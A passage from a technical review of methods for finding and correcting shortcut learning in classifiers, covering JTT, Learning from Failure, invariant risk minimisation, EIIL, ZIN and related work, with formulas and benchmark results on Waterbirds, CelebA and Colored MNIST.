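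On CivilComments, JTT's error set was almost entirely toxic comments. For all eight demographic groups, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training set, while non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common. Non-toxic comments that mention a demographic group are the obvious counterexamples to this shortcut, so JTT left nearly all of them out of the error set. It seems to have helped mainly by giving more weight to the rarer class. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this data set. JTT's high score on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that it finds counterexamples.

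### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues had already used a first model's mistakes in 2020, but they trained the two networks at the same time. The first network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}.$$

The gradient of the generalized cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss, −log p, multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its ordinary influence on training, and an example with p = 0.1 keeps 32%. Training therefore favors examples the network already classifies well, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.

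The second network trains with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_B(x)}{\text{CE}_B(x) + \text{CE}_D(x)}$$

where CE_B is the ordinary loss of the first, biased network on that example and CE_D is the loss of the second. Suppose the first network gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.05 and the second gives it 0.5. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09.

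When 95% of the coloured digits matched their colour, the method raised accuracy on test images with unrelated colours from 77.6% to 85.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 84.5%. Strengthening the first network's bias was essential. With 99% matching, the method reached 74.0%, but when Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the ordinary loss, it reached 49.9%, about the same as standard training. An ordinary network also learns part of the intended feature, so its mistakes identify counterexamples less reliably.

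Liu and colleagues found that Learning from Failure reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for JTT. They argue that updating both models together makes training unstable, and an experiment with JTT partly supports this. When they recomputed the error set from the final model's current mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. With updates every 50 epochs, it was 88.6%, slightly better than with a fixed error set.

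Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the training set has examples that conflict with the shortcut, for the second network to focus on. But they designed one of their experiments to have hardly any. They collected photographs of six actions and put those showing an action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, in the training set, and those showing the same actions in other places in the test set. Learning from Failure scored 63.0% on the test set and standard training scored 51.9%, though the standard training result varied by about six points between runs.

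One possible explanation is that the place is less obvious in some training photographs. These would be harder for the first network, so the second would give them more weight and learn more about the action. If so, the method can help without counterexamples when the shortcut is harder to see in some images. But the place would predict the training labels as well as the action does, so a developer could not tell from those labels whether the method had helped.

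### The group labels that JTT still needs

Choosing T, λ and the other settings by worst-group validation accuracy requires group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure's fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. On both datasets, both methods then had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

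This happens because the settings that help the worst group tend to lower average accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties on large parameter values and longer training, both of which make it easier for a model to memorise the counterexamples.

JTT still reached 86.9% with only a tenth of the original Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. If the 119 images have the same share of waterbirds as the training set, only about 14 of them show a waterbird on land, so one mistake on that group changes its accuracy by about seven points.

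Labelling 119 backgrounds takes little time, but the developer has to know to label the background. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in practice. JTT is therefore most useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut but doesn't have the resources to label the whole training set for it.

Such a developer could also use her few group labels to train the model directly. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, train a network in the standard way on examples without group labels, then use group DRO to retrain only its last layer on separate examples that have them. They use separate examples because the network has memorised the images it trained on, and its features separated minority groups from majority groups better on images it had not seen. With this method, the developer doesn't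 need to build an error set or choose its settings, and only has to choose how to divide the data between the two steps.

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, point out a further weakness of two-stage methods such as JTT and environment inference. If the first stage fails, for instance because the first model has memorised the training set, the second stage inherits its errors. Their method has one stage and uses whatever group labels exist. For the remaining examples, it assumes the group assignment that gives the worst loss while roughly matching the estimated group sizes. These sizes can be estimated from the examples with group labels, but if those include no waterbirds on land, the method would treat that group as nearly empty.

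### Detection without early stopping or group labels

Several methods from 2026 try to remove the need for early stopping, group-labelled validation data or both. One is Kumar's test, which disturbs a trained model's inputs and flags those whose predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, it blurs each image with a filter about a tenth of the image's width. Kumar's explanation is that the model has memorised the counterexamples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives this some support, finding that a small set of neurons strongly affects a network's accuracy on minority examples during training but hardly affects its accuracy on the majority.

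The table compares the images Kumar flagged on Waterbirds with the JTT error set. The two come from different training runs, so small differences mean little.

| | JTT error set | Blur test |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | about 257 | 462 |
| Counterexamples among them | about 117 | 169 |
| Share of all 240 counterexamples found | 49% | 70% |
| Waterbirds on land found, out of 56 | 49 | 39 |
| Share of flagged images that are counterexamples | 46% | 37% |

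Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains, drawing equally from the four resulting sets. The false alarms dilute the counterexamples, though he considers them mostly harmless because giving extra weight to an ordinary image does little damage. About two thirds of the flagged landbirds were ordinary landbirds on land, so only about 18% of the landbirds in retraining were on water, compared with 50% with the true groups. This may be why accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, while the true groups gave 89.7%. The worst group, waterbirds on land, gained much more and reached 80.8%.

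The blur test needs no group labels, but it may depend on the kind of shortcut. Kumar's filter removes fine detail and keeps colour and coarse structure, so a water background stays recognisable. If the shortcut were a small mark in the corner of an X-ray, blurring could erase it, and predictions might then change on the ordinary images instead of the counterexamples. Kumar tested one data set with a single run and did not vary the filter size. The test also assumes the model memorised the counterexamples, so it would miss any that the model classifies by the intended feature.

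Fazla and Hashemi also start with a biased model, but they use its loss throughout training instead of its mistakes at one moment. After each epoch they weight each example by exp(−loss/median loss). An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, one at the median gets 0.37 and one at three times the median gets 0.05. As in Learning from Failure, the model concentrates on the examples that the shortcut makes easy.

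They then freeze this model and train a second one on the sum of its own output and the logarithm of the first model's probabilities. The first model already accounts for what the shortcut predicts, so the second has to learn the rest, which is mostly the intended feature. They score each example by its average loss under each model. The first score measures how hard the shortcut makes the example, and the second measures how hard the intended feature is to recognise.

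The method uses these scores to select 10% of the training set. A clustering algorithm separates the examples with a high first score. The method takes as many of those as fit and fills any remaining places with other examples chosen by the second score. On Waterbirds, 10% is about 480 images, half of which would be counterexamples if the selection included all of them. Standard training on the selected images, with the two classes weighted equally, reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.2% on the full training set. This is almost as good as the 92.7% reached with a random 10% containing equal numbers from each true group, which requires knowing the groups. The method lowered average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%.

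Fazla and Hashemi describe their method as using no group labels in training or validation, but it assumes that each class has a majority that matches the shortcut and a minority that does not. The clustering step always divides the examples into two sets, even if the training set has no counterexamples. In that case, the set with high scores would contain images that are hard for some other reason, such as waterbirds on a pond that looks like a meadow. A developer would have to look at the selected images to notice this.

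*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) addresses the risk that a split based on one model's features reflects noise or ordinary variation among the images instead of the shortcut. Its method, CHORD, takes candidate splits from several representations of the same images and tests each one in the features of the model that needs correcting. A split that reflects only the quirks of one representation is then less likely to mislead the correction. CHORD needs no group labels in training, but it assumes the model's features still carry enough information about the intended feature to classify by it. Agreement between representations also can't reveal a complete correlation, because every waterbird would be on water whichever representation is used.

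## Inferring environments from unlabelled variation

JTT gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. Environment inference also starts from a first model, but uses it to split the training set into subsets that differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label. A second model then has to make predictions that suit every subset equally well, which it can't do if it relies on the shortcut.

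### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues developed the training method for data that already comes in such subsets. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Green predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, whereas the shape of a cow is the same everywhere. Each country's photographs form an *environment*, a subset in which the shortcut's link to the label has its own strength. Shuffling the two collections together loses the information that the link varies. This kind of shuffling happened in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, when its developers mixed the digits of different writers.

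The method treats a network as a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. For the usual losses, this means that the same features must imply the same expected label in any two environments e and e′:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\,e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\,e']$$

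A representation that records green pasture fails this test. Checking it exactly would require solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\rVert^2$$

Here R^e is the average loss in environment e, Φ is now the whole model, and w is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. This happens when the model's predictions are too confident or not confident enough for that environment.

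The shortcut's correlation with the label has to differ between environments. Two random halves of a data set have the same correlations, so the penalty can't separate the shortcut from the intended feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models that requires more environments as the representation grows, though they found that two were often enough in practice.

### Colored MNIST

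Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST. They labelled each digit by whether it was 0–4 or 5–9, then flipped the label at random in 25% of images. They coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the resulting label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test environment, the colour matches the label in only 10% of images. Shape is the intended feature and colour is the shortcut. A model that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy in any environment.

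Pooling the two training environments, which have 25,000 images each, gives these expected counts:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% | 31,875 |
| Yes | No | 11.25% | 5,625 |
| No | Yes | 21.25% | 10,625 |
| No | No | 3.75% | 1,875 |

There are 5,625 counterexamples, but almost twice as many conflicting images have a label that matches the colour. On the pooled labels alone, colour is the more accurate rule, at 85% against 75%.

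The penalty can reverse this. A model that uses only colour fits the pooled data best when it is 85% confident, which means its output is plus or minus 1.73 (the logarithm of 0.85/0.15). The gradient is then 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 where colour is right 90% of the time, and +0.087 where colour is right 80% of the time. The penalty is the sum of the squared gradients, 0.015. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a penalty of zero but a higher loss, at 0.56 per environment compared with 0.42. Its loss plus λ times the penalty is therefore lower than the colour model's only if λ is above about 19.

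This comparison covers only two pure rules, but a network can also mix them. According to *Fishr* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues chose a λ of about 91,257 by random search over 50 trials and applied it after a warm-up of 190 steps. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that results often depend on λ, but there is no known principled way to choose it. Its experiments with randomly drawn settings show that the penalty can fail on Colored MNIST even when the environments are known.

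### Splitting the data with a reference model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, remove the need for known environments. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, for two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
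3. Assign the examples to environments accordingly and train a new model with a method that uses environments.

The second step maximises

$$\sum_{e}\Big\lVert \nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\rVert$$

where Φ̃ is the reference model and N the number of examples. Arjovsky and colleagues hold the environments fixed and change the model to lower the penalty, whereas here the model is fixed and the environments change to raise it.

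On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mostly on colour. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a model that uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates the invariance condition puts the examples whose shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Colored MNIST, this split would put about 42,500 images in the first environment and 7,500 in the second. Green digits would then all have one label in the first environment and the opposite label in the second, whereas the expected label for a green digit differs by only 0.1 between the original environments. Shape would still match the label 75% of the time in both inferred environments, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose each colour from the final label without regard to shape.

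The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Environments | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 86.3 | 13.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Original | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| EIIL | Inferred | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| Standard training on grey images | None | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| Learning from Failure | None | 15.0 | 90.0 |

EIIL did slightly better than training with the original environments, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The last row shows that test accuracy can be a misleading way to judge methods. Learning from Failure, which trains one network on another's mistakes, scored above 75%, the most a model can achieve using shape alone. Creager and colleagues explain that it had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour indicated, which works only because the correlation was reversed in the test data.

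On Waterbirds, they trained the reference model for a single epoch, because models trained for longer gave worse splits. They suspect that a network relies most on the background early in training. Most of the counterexamples ended up in the same environment. Training with group DRO on the two environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% and lowered average accuracy only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Group DRO with the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%.

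Group DRO minimises the worst loss over environments instead of using the invariance penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, which does not in general remove a shortcut. But if the split of Waterbirds were perfect, giving both environments equal total weight would spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, and the background would no longer predict the label.

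The penalty mattered more on a 1994 US census data set that Creager and colleagues resampled so that race and sex predicted income in training and predicted the opposite in testing. Their complete method reached 79.8% test accuracy. Without the penalty, but still weighting each inferred environment equally, it reached 69.2%. With the penalty but random environments, it reached 17.6%. They chose the settings by test accuracy, so these figures are optimistic.

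On CivilComments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% for group DRO with information about the demographic groups. Because the data set is large, Creager and colleagues used a quicker split that, like JTT, puts the reference model's mistakes in one environment and everything else in the other. They chose the reference model by the final worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its mistakes are all the comments of the other class, so the two environments were the toxic and the non-toxic comments. EIIL therefore gained from balancing the classes, as JTT seems to have done on the same data, rather than from finding a shortcut.

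### When the reference model relies on the intended feature

Creager and colleagues then varied the fraction of Colored MNIST labels they flipped. Colour still matches the final label in 85% of the pooled images, but shape matches it more often when fewer labels are flipped. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL did at least as well as training with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than training with the original environments but better than standard training. Below 10%, standard training did well and EIIL failed.

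When few labels are flipped, shape predicts the label better than colour, so the reference model learns shape. The second step puts the images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The link between shape and label differs between these environments, so the final model learns to avoid shape. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a rule that used only colour, the method worked at every level of label flipping.

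A developer can therefore make a good model worse by running EIIL on it. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data that reflects the kind of change expected in use. But a developer who has such data already has evidence about the shortcut from outside the training set.

### One pooled data set, two possible intended features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that this problem isn't specific to EIIL. They construct a second data set, MCOLOR, in which colour is the intended feature and shape is the shortcut.

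| | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | Shape | Colour |
| Intended feature matches the label | 75% in both environments | 85% in both environments |
| Shortcut matches the label | 80% and 90% | 80% and 70% |
| Shape matches the label, pooled | 75% | 75% |
| Colour matches the label, pooled | 85% | 85% |

In both cases, whether one feature matches the label is independent of whether the other does. The pooled data sets therefore have the same four shares as in the table of counts above, and no method that uses only images and labels can tell them apart. If the environments are known, it is easy to see which feature has the stable link to the label.

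In the test data of both sets, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Original environments given | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL learned shape on both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. It assumes that whatever a standard model learns is the shortcut. It succeeded on Colored MNIST because that assumption is true there, but the assumption is false on MCOLOR.

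Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled distribution of intended features, shortcuts and labels has such a twin, another process that produces the same distribution with different intended features. In the simplest case, the proof swaps the roles of the intended feature and the shortcut. The new process draws the shortcut first, then the label conditional on the shortcut, and then the former intended feature conditional on both. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the original distribution.

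The theorem covers data with counterexamples, but how much it matters depends on how well the intended feature fits. In Waterbirds, the label matches the bird in every image, so no split of the data can make that link vary. A developer who assumes that the labels are accurate has good reason to prefer the bird rule. In Colored MNIST, neither rule fits all the labels, and the shortcut fits better. With a complete correlation, both rules fit perfectly in every subset, so there is no variation to find.

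Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) give an even simpler example in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They study graphs, networks of connected points that can represent molecules, in which one part determines the label and another is the shortcut. The intended part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both of their environments, while the shortcut disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are mixed equally, both parts disagree 20% of the time. Swapping the names of the two parts leaves the mixed data unchanged, so the data can't show which part is the intended one.

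They propose two assumptions to exclude such cases. *Variation sufficiency* requires every shortcut's link to the label to differ between at least two environments, while the intended part's link stays the same. *Variation consistency* requires the same part, either the shortcut or the intended one, to be the stronger predictor in every environment. This rules out their example, where the shortcut is the stronger predictor in one environment and the weaker in the other.

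Chen, Bian and colleagues also write that the second assumption resolves the counterexample from Lin and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to do so by itself. Colour predicts the label better than shape in every environment of both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, so both data sets satisfy the assumption, and their pooled data is still the same. Someone still has to know whether the stronger feature is the shortcut. The method that Chen, Bian and colleagues propose gets this information from an assistant model that has to be sensitive to changes of environment, and EIIL needs much the same from its reference model.

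### An extra variable that restores the environments

Lin and colleagues instead add information about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. They call this variable Z. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments using only Z. It trains the model and the split against each other:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

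R is the loss on all the data, and R_ρ(k) is the loss in environment k. The term in brackets is how much the loss in environment k would fall if it had its own classifier ω_k instead of the shared classifier ω.

The method identifies the intended features only if Z meets two conditions. Here H(Y | X) is the lowest achievable loss when predicting the label Y from X, X_v is the intended features, and X_s is a shortcut.

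- For every split ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Once the intended features are known, Z gives no further help in predicting the label.
- For every shortcut there is a split ρ for which H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is at least some positive constant. In other words, the shortcut's link to the label must vary with Z.

For bird photographs, Z could be the date. The first condition holds if the date gives no further information about the label once the species is known. The second holds if the share of waterbirds photographed on water changes over the year. Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient when the model chooses among separate features, given some further assumptions, and that the method fails if either condition is not met.

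EIIL violates the first condition because it assigns examples to environments one by one, so an assignment can depend on the example's own label. In the extreme case, all examples with one label go to one environment and all the others go to the second. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that this split is among those that maximise the penalty. No feature, including the intended one, can then have the same link to the label in both environments.

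Lin and colleagues tested the conditions on artificial data spread over a square map. The intended feature matched the label 80% of the time, while the shortcut matched it 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other. The table shows the lowest accuracy across four test sets in which the shortcut matched the label between 10% and 99.9% of the time.

| Information used to split the data | Condition violated | Worst accuracy |
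|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| Only the coordinate along which the shortcut varies | None | 77.2% |
| Only the other coordinate | Second | 16.8% |
| The model's inputs | First | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | First | 58.9% |

In another experiment, the strength of the shortcut changed over time, and ZIN received the time of each example. The intended feature matched the label in 90% of examples. The first column gives the shortcut's average strength, calculated from its strengths in the two halves of the period.

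| Shortcut matches the label, on average | Standard training | EIIL | ZIN | Invariant risk minimisation with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| 95% | 23.4 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

These are again the worst accuracies over the four test sets. EIIL did much worse than standard training when the shortcut was the weaker feature and much better when it was the stronger one, as in the experiment with flipped labels. In all three cases, ZIN nearly matched the method that was given the true environments.

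Real metadata helps less reliably. On the CelebA faces, with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut, ZIN used other annotations of each face, such as "young" or "eyeglasses". Its worst accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as for standard training, and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. In land cover classification from satellite data, splitting by location gave 66.1% accuracy on a new continent and splitting by climate gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the first condition, because climate helps to predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% on this task without any extra variable, so its assumption about the reference model may have held.

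### Why a majority and a minority are sometimes not enough

Even if the reference model relies only on shortcuts, splitting the data into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong can fail. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that a split must meet, assuming that the intended feature and the shortcuts are independent of each other among examples with the same label.

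One criterion, *falsity exposure*, requires that anything computed from the shortcuts that predicts the label must predict it better in some subsets than in others. Otherwise the final model can use it without a penalty.

Data with two shortcuts can violate this. Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images and a small patch in the corner matches the label in 80%, independently within each label. A reference model that uses both will follow the colour whenever they disagree, so its mistakes are exactly the images with the wrong colour. The patch still matches the label in 80% of the images in each subset, so its correlation with the label looks stable and the final model can rely on it.

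Chen, Xiong and colleagues built such a data set from MNIST, again with 25% of the labels flipped. When they chose settings using data like the test data, standard training reached 54.5% accuracy, and EIIL with a reference model trained in the standard way reached 63.6%. Splitting the data perfectly by the stronger shortcut gave only 63.9%, so a better reference model would not have solved the problem.

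Their other criterion, *label balance*, requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every subset. On MultiNLI, the task of deciding how two sentences relate, the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one of EIIL's subsets and 0.17 in the other. For a sentence pair whose meaning favours neither of these two labels, the best estimate of the first label's probability would be 74% in one subset and 15% in the other, so even a model that used only the meaning would violate the invariance condition.

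A perfect split of Waterbirds meets this criterion, with 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird in both the majority and the minority. A split based on a first model's mistakes may not. JTT's error set contained about 72 landbirds and 185 waterbirds, a ratio of 0.4, compared with 3.9 among the remaining images. The extra waterbirds helped JTT, which only repeats these examples. But if the same set were used as an environment for the invariance penalty, the penalty would discourage the model from relying on the bird as well as the background.

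Chen, Xiong and colleagues propose SCILL, which meets both criteria if the reference model is good enough. It groups examples by the reference model's output, so that the output no longer predicts the label within each group, then reweights them to balance the labels. On the data with two shortcuts, it reached 67.5% with a trained reference model and 70.2% with the true shortcut values instead. SCILL still needs a reference model that relies only on shortcuts, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity between Colored MNIST and MCOLOR.

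The choice of settings mattered even more for EIIL. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues chose them by accuracy on validation data with the same correlations as the training data, EIIL and standard training both scored 50.6% on the test data, and SCILL scored 62.5%.

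## How detection fails as counterexamples become rare

JTT and environment inference both rely on a first model that gets the counterexamples wrong. That model also makes other mistakes, which make up a larger share of its errors as counterexamples become rarer.

### The precision of the error set

Suppose the first model follows the background rule exactly, which is the best case for detection. Let p be the share of training images on which bird and background conflict, and let e be the share of labels that are wrong, with the mistakes spread at random over all images. The model's prediction differs from the label if the image conflicts and its label is right, which makes it a counterexample. It also differs if the image is an ordinary one with a wrong label. Counterexamples make up p(1 − e) of the training set, which is almost p when few labels are wrong, and mislabelled ordinary images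 make up (1 − p)e. The *precision* of the error set, meaning the share of it that consists of counterexamples, is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}.$$

The precision is exactly 50% when p equals e. The table describes a training set of 100,000 images, 1% of them mislabeled. The last two columns show how well each rule fits the data after JTT repeats every image in the error set 100 times, as Liu and colleagues did on Waterbirds.

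| Conflicting images (p) | Counterexamples in the error set | Mislabelled ordinary images in it | Precision | Fit of bird rule after repetition | Fit of background rule after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 950 | 84% | 86% | 14% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 52% | 47% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

You can't tell from the size of the error set whether any counterexamples exist. The set contains 1,098 images at p = 0.1% and 1,000 at p = 0, but a slightly higher rate of labelling mistakes would produce the same difference.

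Repetition still helps a little at 0.1%, raising the bird rule's lead over the background rule from about 0.1 percentage points to about 5. But almost half of the repeated data is then mislabelled images, which the final model has to either memorise or learn from. With no counterexamples, the mislabelled images, each repeated 100 times, slightly outnumber the 99,000 correctly labelled ones.

Real first models are less precise than this. They classify some counterexamples correctly and some ordinary, correctly labelled images wrongly. If the model misclassifies a share r of the counterexamples and a share f of all other images, the precision follows from

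$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the error set that Liu and colleagues found on Waterbirds, r was 49% and f was 3.1%, so precision was 46% at a counterexample rate of 5%. With the same r and f, precision would fall to 14% at a rate of 1% and to 1.6% at 0.1%. A model trained on fewer counterexamples would probably rely more on the background, so r might rise. But even if the model misclassified every counterexample, precision at 0.1% would be only about 3% with the same f.

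Low precision does less harm when the false alarms have correct labels. A hard photograph of a waterbird on water still fits the bird rule, however often JTT repeats it. Repeating a mislabelled photograph does more harm because it fits neither the bird rule nor the background rule.

### Accuracy from 5% down to 0.5%

Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, compared methods on two benchmarks with different counterexample rates. One consists of coloured handwritten digits like those Nam and colleagues used. The other, Corrupted CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and each kind usually has its own type of image corruption. The test images have no such correlation, so guessing would score 10%.

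Their own method looks for the shortcut in four steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way on a random 10% of the training set, so that it relies heavily on the shortcut.
2. In each class, keep the half of the images on which this model is most confident. These should include few counterexamples.
3. Train a new model on the images that remain, and repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.
4. Treat the last model's prediction for each image as the image's shortcut value.

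Comparing these predictions with the labels gives a table of counts, in which the cells where the two differ should contain the counterexamples. The method then trains a final model and gives each image of class y with shortcut value s the weight

$$w = \frac{q_s N_y}{M_{sy}^2}.$$

Here M_sy is the number of images in the cell, N_y is the number in the class, and q_s is the share of all images with that shortcut value. Because of the square, images in small cells get far more weight than they would if every cell counted equally.

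The table shows test accuracy in per cent at each counterexample rate. uLA is another method that needs no group labels. It gets its information about the shortcut from a network trained on images without labels. Group DRO uses the true group labels.

| Method | Digits 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | Photographs 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.2 | 52.1 | 65.9 | 82.2 | 23.1 | 25.8 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
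| Learning from Failure | 52.5 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 28.6 | 33.1 | 39.9 | 50.3 |
| Group DRO | 63.1 | 68.8 | 76.3 | 84.2 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 45.8 | 57.3 |
| uLA | 75.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.8 | 34.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 74.5 |
| Zhao and Zhang | 89.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 98.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 71.7 | 78.1 |

Every method did worse as counterexamples became rarer, but by very different amounts. On the digits, when the rate of counterexamples fell from 5% to 0.5%, standard training lost 47 points of accuracy and Zhao and Zhang's method lost 9. On the photographs, their method lost 23 points. uLA's accuracy on the photographs barely changed between 2% and 1% but fell by 28 points at 0.5%, so a method that works at one rate may fail at half that rate.

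When 5% of the training images were counterexamples, giving Zhao and Zhang's method the true groups raised its accuracy by less than half a point on either benchmark, so detection was not the limiting factor at that rate. Group DRO did much worse even with the true groups, so knowing which images are counterexamples does not guarantee a good model when there are few of them. The digit collection has 60,000 training images, so a rate of 0.5% leaves at most 300 counterexamples, or about 30 per digit.

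A developer would probably get worse results than these on her own data. The labels in both collections are fairly accurate, so the benchmarks hardly test the problem in the first table, where wrong labels outnumber counterexamples. The figures also vary between implementations. Nam and colleagues got 74.0% from Learning from Failure on digits with 1% counterexamples, compared with 61.9% here.

Zhao and Zhang also checked how well different methods recover the smallest group. JTT had low precision because it included many majority images. XRM, which infers groups from a pair of biased models, had low recall because it placed many counterexamples in the majority. Their own method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of 0.72 on the photographs with 5% counterexamples and 0.64 on Waterbirds.

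*Diversify and Disambiguate* tests counterexample rates down to zero. Each image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and the photograph determines the label. At a mix ratio of 0, the digit and photograph always agree, and at a ratio of 1 they are unrelated. If the ratio is the share of images taken from the unrelated set, the counterexample rate is half the ratio. At a ratio of 0, standard training, JTT and group DRO reached no more than 50% accuracy. A model that uses only the digit gets 50%, because it is right on every matching test image and wrong on every conflicting one. At higher ratios, the methods' accuracies became similar.

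The paper's own method exceeded 75% at a ratio of 0, but it depends on additional unlabelled images without the correlation. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that methods of this kind fall to chance when the correlation is complete in the unlabelled images too.

### Shortcuts that are almost as hard as the intended feature

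The formulas above assume that the first model learns the shortcut and little else. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tests what happens when this assumption fails, using artificial inputs of +1s and −1s. The intended feature depends on one set of positions, the shortcut depends on another, and the remaining positions are random. The label always follows the intended feature, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, so the counterexample rate is 1 − λ.

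Qiu and colleagues used two types of feature and made each one harder by increasing the number of positions it depends on. A parity feature is the product of the values in its positions, so a network has to use all of them together. A staircase feature is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, so a network can learn it one term at a time. They consider staircases closer to real data, where learning simple patterns helps with harder ones.

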